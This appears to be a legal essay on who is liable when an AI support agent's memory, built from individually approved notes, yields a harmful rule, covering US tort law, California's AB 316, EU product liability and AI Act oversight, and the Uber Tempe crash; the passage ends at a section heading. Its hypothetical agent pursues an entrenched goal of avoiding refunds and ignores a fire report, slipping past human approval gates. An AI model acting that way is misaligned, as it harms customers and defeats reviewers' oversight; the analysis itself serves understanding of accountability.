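In the closest real case, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt in 2022 that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and legal defences, describes the dispute that followed. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" and that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, reasoning that a company is responsible for its whole website, including the chatbot.

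The chatbot in Moffatt made a false statement, whereas everything the shop's agent told its customer was true, so the customer would have a stronger claim based on the refund promise than on having been misled. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. But the airline would probably have fared no better if an employee had approved the chatbot's answer beforehand.

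In the European Union, the customer also has rights that don't depend on the shop's 30-day policy. A seller there is liable to consumers for at least two years for faults that existed on delivery. The seller may usually repair or replace the product first, but must refund the customer if that fails.

If she seeks only the refund, the shop is the only realistic defendant. The developer and any separate memory vendor promised her nothing, and she lost only money. American courts generally don't allow negligence or product liability claims for purely financial loss (the economic loss rule), and the EU's product liability rules also exclude such losses.

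### If the heater had caught fire

The developer and the vendor become realistic defendants once somebody is hurt. Suppose the customer had told the agent that the heater smelled of burning. The agent, following the same rule, began with setup help and asked her to switch the heater on again. The heater caught fire, burned her hand and damaged her flat. If the heater's manufacturer, the obvious company to sue, has gone out of business, she might turn to the companies behind the agent.

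To win a negligence claim in the United States, she must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused the injury, and that she suffered a loss. Against the shop, the duty and the loss are fairly clear. She has two ways to prove carelessness.

One way to hold the shop liable is through the reviewer. Under the doctrine of respondeat superior, an employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. An AI agent is not an employee in law, so its mistakes alone don't trigger the doctrine. But if an employee reviews the agent's notes, the customer can hold the shop liable for that employee's carelessness. She would have to show that approving the notes was careless, and for most of the six it wasn't. Her case would be even harder if the reviewer was an independent contractor, because a business is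 generally not liable for a contractor's negligence unless it controlled how the contractor worked.

The other way is to show that the shop's managers were careless themselves. They let the system consolidate its memory without approval, showed the reviewer one note at a time, and never told the agent to pass reports of a burning smell to a person. This claim works even if the reviewer did nothing wrong. The shop could argue that the approval gate shows it took care, but the customer could reply that a gate is a weak precaution if reviewers miss most of what they should reject, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands.

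American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant who left out a precaution was negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would have prevented, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that reading through the whole memory store every month would cost the shop $600 a year and would cut the yearly chance of a $200,000 fire by 1 in 200. The expected saving is $1,000, so the shop was negligent not to do it. If the reading would cut the chance by only 1 in 1,000, the saving is $200 and the shop was not negligent. The result depends on a probability that nobody at the shop could have estimated.

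### Who could have foreseen it?

Negligence law holds people to what a reasonable person would have foreseen and avoided. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst argues that AI puts hard-to-understand code between a person's decision and its consequences, so the person may be unable to predict the code's errors or allow for them. He also discusses the limits of human attention when people work with machines, new security weaknesses, and errors that fall unevenly on different groups. If users can't foresee an AI system's errors, courts may find that they were not negligent, and injured people may go uncompensated.

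Selbst was writing about tools that help people make decisions, such as medical diagnoses. A memory reviewer is less able to foresee harm, because the agent may act on a note only months later and in combination with other notes. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in criminal law and extends it to developers, who may be no more able than users to predict what an agent will do.

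I don't expect this difficulty to defeat every claim. Courts usually require only that a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. Nobody could have predicted that six notes about refunds would lead to a burned hand, but a fire is a foreseeable result of bad advice about a faulty heater. What counts as foreseeable also changes as knowledge spreads. Al-Tawaha's and Shao's teams have published evidence that ordinary notes and honest ratings can make agents act unsafely. A company that sells memory systems ought to know this research, but a support employee reviewing notes can hardly be expected to. As such research accumulates, negligence should become easier to prove against developers, but not much easier to prove against reviewers.

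### Design defects and poor warnings

In the United States, the customer could also bring a product liability claim against the developer. The rules vary by state, but many courts draw on the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law on civil wrongs. Under the *Restatement*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it.

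For the shop's agent, the alternative design could be a screen that shows related notes together, or a consolidation process that holds any new rule for approval and records its sources. Anthropic already lets customers review a consolidated store before they use it, which would help show that such designs are practical. The developer might answer that the shop had that option and turned it off. This is a good answer if the developer explained the danger, but not if it recommended that setting or made it the default.

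Under the *Restatement*, a product is also defective if it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The developer could usefully warn deployers that several accurate notes can combine into a harmful rule, and that reviewers may not notice. If the developer gave no such warning, the customer would have to show that the shop would have acted on one. A warning doesn't excuse a design that the developer could reasonably have made safer.

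For a product liability claim, a court would first have to accept that the agent is a product, since product liability generally doesn't cover services or ideas. American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of a chatbot app to go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but this was an early ruling, not a final judgment. If the agent is not a product, the customer can still sue the developer for negligence.

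A separate memory vendor would be harder to sue. The maker of a component is generally liable if the component was defective, or if the maker substantially helped build it into a product whose design caused the harm. A memory store that saved the six notes and returned them accurately worked correctly. The customer has a much better case if the vendor's consolidation process wrote "Settle complaints without a refund where possible".

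### Does the approval break the causal chain?

The developer's natural defence is that a person at the shop read the notes and approved them. American lawyers call a later act that ends an earlier party's responsibility a superseding cause, but a foreseeable mistake usually doesn't qualify. Under the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone else's later act doesn't protect a defendant whose conduct was negligent because that act was likely. For example, a builder who leaves a deep hole unfenced is still liable if a passer-by carelessly bumps another person into it.

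An approval gate exists because an agent's proposals are sometimes wrong, and it leaves the risk that the reviewer will miss a bad one. A developer would struggle to call such a miss extraordinary, given how often people in experiments approved what they should have rejected. The developer would have a much stronger argument if the reviewer had known that a note would endanger customers and had approved it anyway.

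In the refund case, it's also doubtful that any one approval caused the fire. The ordinary test is whether the harm would have happened without the act, and rejecting one note might not have prevented the fire. A court could still treat the six approvals together as one cause, and courts have other tests for when each of several causes was enough to produce the harm. But a reviewer's name beside one note doesn't prove that approving it made a difference.

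Under the American "learned intermediary" doctrine, a drug manufacturer that adequately warns doctors about a medicine usually has no duty to warn their patients, because the doctor weighs the risks for each patient. A developer could argue that a deployer's reviewer has the same role. The comparison seems weak to me, because a doctor has long training, full information about the drug, and the patient in the room, while the shop's reviewer had only one sentence and a customer's message. A pharmacist who reviewed a prescription agent's memory with its full history on the screen would be more like the doctor.

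A reviewer's approval can reduce what the developer pays, even if it doesn't end the developer's liability. In most American states, juries divide fault among the parties by percentage, and they may assign a share to a careless reviewer.

### California's AB 316

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The wording covers the shop, the agent's developer and probably a memory vendor whose own software uses AI.

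The change is fairly small. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this argument, and noted that plaintiffs must still prove every part of their case. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill because they feared it would also keep out evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Amendments made on 2 September 2025 clarified whether such evidence is allowed, according to a later analysis of the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), and the final text expressly allows all three kinds.

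Under AB 316, a developer can't argue in a California court that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that a reviewer approved the notes. The law doesn't create a crumple zone, but it still lets a defendant blame the reviewer. The shop gains little by blaming its own employee, since it has to pay for that employee's negligence, but it may gain something by blaming a contractor.

Suppose a jury finds the shop, the developer and a freelance reviewer negligent, and divides the fault 50%, 30% and 20%. It sets the customer's damages at $100,000, with $60,000 for medical bills and repairs and $40,000 for pain. Under California law, the customer can collect the whole $60,000 from any of the three, but each owes only its own share of the $40,000. The reviewer's share is $8,000, which the customer loses if the reviewer can't pay. If the reviewer had been the shop's employee, the shop would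 owe that $8,000 too.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

In the EU, the customer may soon be able to claim against the developer without proving that anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable when a defective product causes injury, property damage or loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for work. Its definition of a product includes software. The directive's recitals, introductory notes that guide courts but are not binding, specifically name AI systems and cover software used through the cloud. The customer's burned hand and damaged flat qualify, but a lost refund alone would not.

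The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Many summaries give 9 December because the text read "after 9 December" until it was corrected in May 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. An agent already on sale by then would normally fall under the old rules unless it later changes substantially. According to the recitals, such a change can come from "the continuous learning of an AI system", and the product then counts as new from the time of the change. It is an open question whether a year of approved notes could amount to such a change.

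The EU Product Liability Directive works through national laws, which the 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. The German parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026) and passed the law that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The German law covers apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria still had no government bill before its parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Where a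 state is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

### Defects that develop after the sale

The developer might argue that the agent was safe when the shop bought it and that the shop's own notes made it dangerous. A manufacturer normally escapes liability under the directive if it proves that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. But this defence fails if the defect is due to software still within the manufacturer's control, and control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The developer of a cloud-based agent can almost always supply them.

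The directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to "continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. Under its recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Acting on an entrenched goal is a good example of such behaviour.

Agent memory fits this wording slightly awkwardly, since the model's weights don't change and some lawyers may say that nothing has learned. That objection seems weak, because the agent behaves differently after storing the notes and "acquire new features" is a broad phrase. A better objection rests on another recital, under which information is not a product and liability should not extend to the content of digital files, such as e-books. The developer could describe the six notes as information belonging to the shop, which the software merely read.

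The customer could reply that people don't read these notes as they would an e-book. The software wrote the notes, and they direct what it does. Her argument is strongest for the sentence that consolidation produced, which no person wrote or saw, and weakest for a note that the reviewer rewrote by hand. Courts will have to decide which notes count as information, like the text of an e-book, and which count as part of the software. That distinction could matter more to memory cases than anything else in the directive.

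The developer also has a defence if scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was in the developer's control. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the developer knew, so published research on memory would count against the developer. States may remove this defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith.

### When the reviewer is at fault too

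The directive is clearer than American law about a reviewer's mistake. Under it, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person stays the same when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. The shop's reviewer is a third party in a dispute between the customer and the developer, so if the agent was defective, the developer owes the customer full compensation even if the reviewer was careless. The developer may then try to recover some of the money from others under national law.

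The reviewer's carelessness may not count as an outside event. According to the European Union's recitals, the reasonably foreseeable use of a product includes the behaviour of a machine's user who loses concentration. Approval fatigue seems similar enough that a developer should design for it. They also state that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. On that reasoning, an instruction on the approval screen to check each note carefully would not help the developer much.

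The position is different when the injured person is also the reviewer, which can happen in Hermes Agent and many other products because users review the notes themselves. Under EU law, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. A user who approved a note and was then hurt by the agent's use of it could therefore lose part of the claim. Approval thus protects the developer more when users approve notes that harm themselves than when an employee approves notes that harm a stranger.

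The developer would have difficulty arguing that the shop changed the product by approving notes and so became its manufacturer. Under the directive, a business becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Changes that the manufacturer authorises remain within its control, and a developer that builds a memory with an approval button has authorised people to use it. The shop runs a greater risk if it puts its own name on the agent, because a company that presents itself as a product's manufacturer is liable as one.

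If an agent's developer built in a separate vendor's memory component or agreed to its use, both companies can be liable for a defect in it, and the customer may claim the full amount from either. If the shop connected an outside memory store on its own, the developer may not be responsible for it, since making a connection possible is not consent. The customer could still sue the vendor if the memory software is a product in its own right. The vendor has a defence if the defect came from the agent's design or the developer's instructions. Free open-source software that comes from outside any business is exempt, but a developer who builds it into a commercial agent is liable for its defects.

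The customer must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it unless the defendant proves otherwise. The recitals say that she need not explain the inner workings of an AI system. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, she can also ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence. This may not get her the approval log if she sues the developer and the shop holds the log, because the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

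### Oversight duties under the AI Act

The EU also regulates human oversight directly, in its AI Act of 2024. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or put their names on them, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

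An employee with no power to reject notes and no time to read them would not meet that description. But both articles cover only high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The second is AI in products that already need safety approval under the laws listed in Annex I, including many medical devices. The shop's refund agent is in neither group. The clinic's agent might be in the second if EU law treats it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

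These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (8 July 2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one, on quality management, had been published.

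It is uncertain whether approving notes one at a time would satisfy Article 14. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out that the usual models of oversight assume clear moments at which a person can step in, which agents often lack. Checking every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while checking overall patterns can catch gradual harm too late. Baum and colleagues would add oversight before the agent acts, in which a person sets rules and limits and revises them after inspecting the results. A memory gate does create a clear moment for a decision that shapes what the agent does later. But the refund goal built up while a reviewer was approving every note, so the gate would also need some inspection of results.

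A breach of the AI Act doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. A breach of Article 14 could still help a claimant under the product liability directive. A court must presume that a product is defective if it doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk that led to the damage, though the manufacturer can rebut this presumption. The presumption might well apply if a high-risk agent's approval screen hid what a reviewer needed to see.

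Article 26 is less useful against a developer, because it covers how the deployer uses a system, not whether the product is safe. A claimant could use a breach as evidence that the deployer was negligent under national law. In Germany, breaking a law that protects individuals can itself be grounds for a claim, but no court has yet decided whether Article 26 is such a law.

### Liability by party

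| Party | Legal basis | Effect of the approval | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, for the lost refund | Contract and consumer law | None | Whether the customer can show that the agent made her miss the deadline |
| Shop, for the fire | Liability for an employee's negligence (US) | Helps the customer if the approval was careless | Whether it was careless to approve true notes |
| Shop, for the fire | Its own negligence | Some evidence of care, but weak if the review was poor | Whether the shop could have foreseen the harm |
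| Developer, for the fire in the US | Negligence, design defect or poor warnings | Usually doesn't break the causal chain, but may reduce the developer's share | Whether the agent is a product, and how a jury would divide the fault |
| Developer, for the fire in the EU | Directive 2024/2853 | None if a third party approved the notes; may reduce compensation if the injured person did | Whether the notes are part of the product or only information |
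| Memory vendor, for the fire | Liability for a defective component | Much the same as for the developer | Whether the defect was in the memory software or in how others used it |
| Provider or deployer of a high-risk system in the EU | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Doesn't by itself show adequate oversight | How far a breach will help a claimant |

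## What can happen to the reviewer personally?

A reviewer can suffer personally for an accident even when a company pays the compensation. If the appliance shop's customer is burned, she will claim against whoever has money or insurance, usually a company. The support employee who approved the six notes may pay her nothing and still lose their job. Dismissal, professional discipline and criminal charges all depend on what the individual did, and a settlement with the victim doesn't prevent any of them.

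No reviewer of agent memory appears to have faced these consequences publicly. The best-documented comparable case is that of a woman whom Uber paid to monitor a self-driving car.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez sat alone behind the wheel. According to the NTSB's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Vasquez had to watch the road and the software, keep her hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet.

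The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was walking into the car's path.

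The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to allow for false alarms and give the driver time to take over. But the car didn't alert the driver when the wait began. After the wait, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash entirely. By then braking couldn't, so with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alert and prepared to slow down gently. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

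Uber had weakened other safeguards too. It had switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second employee from each car. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in less than a year, yet investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked the recordings of Vasquez. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's truck division urged executives to put the second employee back.

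The evidence against Vasquez is strong. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Her eyes were off the road for five of the last six seconds. Hulu's records showed that her account was streaming the talent show *The Voice* throughout the trip. Sperling (2018) reported that the police also thought she seemed to smirk or laugh at times while looking down.

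She told investigators she had been using Uber's tablet, but its log showed she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that her lawyers later said she had been reading work messages on a phone on her knee while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat. The streaming record can't show which phone she was looking at. By either account she wasn't watching the road, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

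The investigators also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from monitoring a system that seldom fails. This doesn't excuse her, because she knew the phone rule and had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road earlier that night. But it counts heavily against Uber, which had made one person's attention the main protection in an emergency. The investigators named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

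Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within ten days, and later with her parents and son. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no further reasons, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted. The following month, investors put $1 billion into Uber's self-driving division.

Vasquez had by then lost her job, along with the rest of Uber's test staff in Tempe. When she applied to Taco Bell, she told Wired, she was told to try again once her legal problems had settled down. In August 2020 a grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide, which could have meant four to eight years in prison. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment. Her lawyer asked for six months' unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame, and the prosecutor replied that she'd had "one job and one job only". The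 judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

Vasquez only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could probably have saved Herzberg by doing what Uber paid her to do. She fits it in that she was the only person charged, although other people had chosen the one-second wait, the single operator and the rare checks.

A memory reviewer would be much harder to prosecute. In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, and recklessness requires knowing of the risk and disregarding it. The shop's reviewer knew of no such risk in February, and no injury was imminent. Unlike a driver, who would have seen Herzberg by paying attention, the reviewer could have read the February notes carefully twice and found nothing wrong. Prosecutors would have a better case against someone who had read a warning that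 a note would stop the agent from reporting fires but approved the note anyway to clear the list.

### The lawyers and the summer reading list

A reviewer is far more likely to lose their job than to be prosecuted, and the person who is fired isn't always the one a court holds responsible. In one recent case, a new lawyer prepared a memorandum with case citations that AI had invented. The senior lawyer in New York who supervised the work didn't check the cases, and neither did the local lawyer she asked to sign and file the document. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the senior lawyer then fired the new one. The judge found that the senior and local lawyers had both failed in their duties, and remarked that the senior lawyer hadn't explained why she treated the mistake as a reason for dismissal instead of a lesson.

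Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026), which appears to describe the same case, reports that one lawyer had to pay $4,000 to a non-profit legal service and the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a group of Philadelphia lawyers. The new lawyer lost a job, which was arguably the worst outcome.

Courts sometimes consider how much chance a person had to check. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third accepted responsibility for the errors but said he had received the filing at the last minute. In another Delaware case, a judge fined a lawyer $2,500 and chose not to penalise his firm, according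 to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

Professional discipline is a separate process, and it can be more serious than a fine because the licensing body can stop someone from practising. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court referred a lawyer to the state bar after finding at least 46 AI fabrications in his filings. Unlike the clinic's receptionist, a nurse or pharmacist who reviewed the same notes would have a licence to lose.

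Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, lost work without any action by a court or licensing body. In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* published a summer reading list that he had prepared with AI. VICE reported that two-thirds of the list's 15 books did not exist. According to Fortune (2025), King Features, which supplied the list to the newspapers, fired him and said he hadn't disclosed his use of AI. In NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*, Buscaglia said the mistake was "on me 100 percent".

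That was generous of him, because King Features had distributed the list without catching the invented books. Willison (2025) noted in *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* that nobody at the *Sun-Times*'s owner had reviewed the section, and that the owner didn't usually review inserts it bought from King Features. The newspaper bore some of the cost, as its chief executive said subscribers would not have to pay for that edition, according to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List*. But Buscaglia is the only person known to have lost work over the list.

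Still, he and the lawyers were far better able to check their material than a memory reviewer is. Anyone can find out in a few minutes whether a novel or a court decision exists, and all the errors were already on the page when they passed it on. The lawyers also had a clear duty, since federal rules require "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" before a lawyer files a document, as the US District Court for the District of Delaware recently repeated. The shop's reviewer could have confirmed every fact in the February notes, but the harm came from later notes and from a consolidation that the reviewer never saw.

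The local lawyer in the Pennsylvania case comes closest to a memory reviewer, because he was approving someone else's work. But even he had the whole document and could have refused to sign it. A reviewer who approved a plainly false note, such as one giving the wrong returns deadline, would be in much the same position as the lawyer and would have little reason to object to a reprimand.

Whether the employer may dismiss the reviewer depends on where the reviewer works. In almost every American state, an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason, so it may never have to show that the blame was fair. In Germany, once someone has been employed for six months at any but the smallest firms, the employer needs a recognised reason to dismiss them, and for misconduct it must usually have given a warning first. A client can often end a freelancer's work by not ordering any more.

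### Can the employer make the reviewer pay?

Reviewers could also have to pay damages. An employee is personally liable for their own negligence even when the employer is liable too, so an injured customer could sue both. An employer that has paid the customer might then try to recover the money from the employee. Such claims are rare because few employees could pay much, but one could ruin a support worker financially.

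Under section 2802 of California's Labor Code, an employer must indemnify (cover) an employee for "all necessary expenditures or losses" that result directly from doing the job. If the burned customer sued the shop's reviewer, the shop would normally have to pay for a reasonable defence and any damages. The employee can't waive this right. The right also covers losses from following an unlawful instruction, unless the employee believed at the time that the instruction was unlawful.

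Section 2865 of the same code weakens this protection by making an employee liable to the employer for damage caused by "a culpable degree of negligence". A shop that wanted its money back could argue that approving 40 notes in five minutes meets that description, and the reviewer could answer that the shop had set the pace.

German labour courts decide how much an employee owes the employer for a loss mainly by how careless the employee was. For slight negligence, the employee owes nothing. For ordinary negligence, the court divides the loss according to the circumstances, including the danger of the work, the employee's pay and whether the employer could have insured against the risk. An employee who was grossly negligent usually owes the full amount, although a court may reduce it if it is far out of proportion to their pay. An employee who caused the loss deliberately owes all of it.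 The employer has to prove that the employee was at fault.

Suppose a German shop has paid a customer €20,000 and claims it back from the reviewer. Approving the 12 January note, which was true and useful, was probably not negligent. Approving the 9 March note without reading the conversations might count as ordinary negligence. If the court set the reviewer's share at a quarter, the reviewer would owe €5,000. The California rule depends first on whether the loss came from the job, so under it the same reviewer could owe nothing.

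In both places, the protection depends on whether the employer can pay. If a customer sues a German employee directly, the employee may owe the customer the full amount and can then require the employer to cover its share. That right is of little use if the employer is insolvent. Indemnity also doesn't help with non-financial consequences. Uber paid for Vasquez's criminal defence lawyer, but she still had to serve probation.

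Contractors may have neither protection. In the earlier California example, the customer could collect $68,000 of her $100,000 from the freelance reviewer, whom the jury found only 20% at fault. The freelancer could then try to recover most of it from the shop and the developer. An employee in the same position could usually make the shop pay the full amount. The freelancer's contract might even require the freelancer to indemnify the shop.

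A reviewer can be an employee even if the agreement says "contractor". California generally treats a worker as an employee unless the business proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade. A reviewer who works through the shop's list at set hours may well be covered by section 2802.

### When the user clicks "approve"

A user who reviews their own agent's memory has no employer to cover a loss, and is often the person harmed. Approving a memory may also weaken their own legal claim. For example, a woman has an agent that reminds her to take her medicines. She approves an accurate note that she prefers fewer messages at night. Months later the agent drops the reminder for her evening heart tablet, and she ends up in hospital. She sues the developer for negligence, and the developer cites her approval of the note in its defence.

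American states treat her own carelessness in different ways. Most apply comparative fault, under which her compensation is

compensation = damages × (1 − her share of the fault)

If her damages were $100,000 and the jury found her 30% at fault, she would receive $70,000 in most states. If it found her 60% at fault, she would receive $40,000 in California but nothing in Texas, which bars claimants who are more than half at fault. In Virginia and a few other places, even a small share of the fault would generally defeat a negligence claim.

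The developer would first have to show that the reviewer was careless. She had approved a true statement about messages, and nothing on the screen mentioned heart tablets. The developer's defence would be stronger if the note had said "skip the evening reminders", and stronger still if the agent had listed which reminders it would drop.

Terms of service can support the same defence. OpenAI's terms of use that took effect in December 2024 require users to "evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case" before they use or share it. In its 2025 consumer terms, Anthropic similarly told users not to rely on outputs or actions without checking them independently. A developer with such a clause could argue that the approval screen gave the user a chance to check, and that she accepted the result when she clicked. She could reply that checking whether a note is accurate is different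 from predicting what an agent will do with it. Providers revise their terms often, so a court would usually look at the version she agreed to.

A limit on damages may matter more than the duty to check. The same OpenAI terms capped the company's liability at $100 or the fees paid over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. For someone paying $20 a month, that is $240. American courts often refuse to apply such limits to gross negligence, and some refuse in cases of personal injury. The EU's new product liability directive bars manufacturers from limiting their liability to an injured person by contract.

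A developer's own guidance could also undermine the defence. Nous Research tells users whose agent forgets things to approve everything pending, so it would be awkward for the company to argue that a user should have studied each note.

### What the log can prove

Most of these disputes would depend on records, and the Uber case shows how records can both help and hurt the same person. The tablet's log contradicted what Vasquez had told investigators, but the driving software's log showed that the car had given her no warning until it was too late to act. Camera footage of the road was much darker than the street had been. The prosecutor who cleared Uber said that the video "likely does not accurately depict the events" and asked for an expert analysis of what the driver would or should have seen, according to Smart Cities Dive. NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found that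 the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough for a driver to see her, which counted against Vasquez.

An approval log needs the same sort of analysis. Most of what memorywire records is a name, a time and a decision, which show that someone said yes but not what they were looking at. For the shop's note of 9 March, about customers who didn't ask for a refund again, different records would support different accounts of the approval.

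| What the log contains | How it could incriminate the reviewer | How it could exonerate the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Name, time and decision | It identifies who let the note in. | It hardly can, except by showing that someone else approved the note. |
| The screen as the reviewer saw it | It may show a warning or a link to the full conversations that the reviewer ignored. | It may show only the note and a customer's "OK, thanks". |
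| Time on screen and length of the queue | Three seconds suggests that the reviewer barely read the note. | Two hundred pending notes and a noon deadline suggest that nobody could have read them properly. |
| Later versions of the note | An unchanged note connects the approval to the harm. | A rewritten note shows that the agent acted on words the reviewer never approved. |

A fuller log is therefore a risk for a careless reviewer, but a careful reviewer needs it to show that the screen hid the other five notes. Reconstructing the screen afterwards may not work, because the developer may have changed the software and the agent may have changed the memory store.

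The reviewer rarely controls these records. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a court can penalise a party that destroys evidence it should have kept. But a dismissed employee who isn't in a lawsuit has no general right to see the log. In the EU, data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, which should cover entries under the reviewer's name but may not extend to the rest of the store. The employer also decides how long to keep each kind of record. If a clinic deleted its screen records after 90 days, those for the March note would be gone by September.

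## Does mandatory approval mainly move blame?

A reviewer could lose a job over a note that looked harmless when it came up. If approval also prevents little harm, then requiring it may do more to supply someone to blame than to make agents safer. The argument for that conclusion runs as follows:

1. Reviewers usually can't foresee what an agent will do with a note.
2. They approve most of the harmful notes they see.
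3. The log records their names.
4. The companies that designed or chose the gate can cite the approvals in their own defence.
5. It is unfair to blame people for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent.
6. So mandatory approval mainly moves blame onto reviewers, and does so unfairly.

Evidence could refute the claims about foresight, catch rates, names and legal defences, but no experiment can settle the moral claim about fairness. The word "mainly" also implies that the gate does little else of value.

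The empirical claims are true of some approval gates and false of others. Hardly anyone could have foreseen what followed from the clinic's March note, but the harm from a note telling an agent to ignore reports of fire would be obvious. No one knows how often reviewers catch bad memory entries, and catch rates for other kinds of approval vary widely. Memorywire's log includes the reviewer's name, while Anthropic's doesn't record approvals.

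The claim about legal defences is the weakest. Blaming an employee who reviewed the notes does little to help the employer, or a developer sued by an injured customer under the EU's new directive. A developer in the United States has more to gain, since a jury may assign part of the fault to the reviewer.

Accident reports also make approval gates look less useful than they are. The public learns about approvals that went wrong, but nobody investigates when a reviewer rejects a bad note and nothing happens.

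### Knowledge and control

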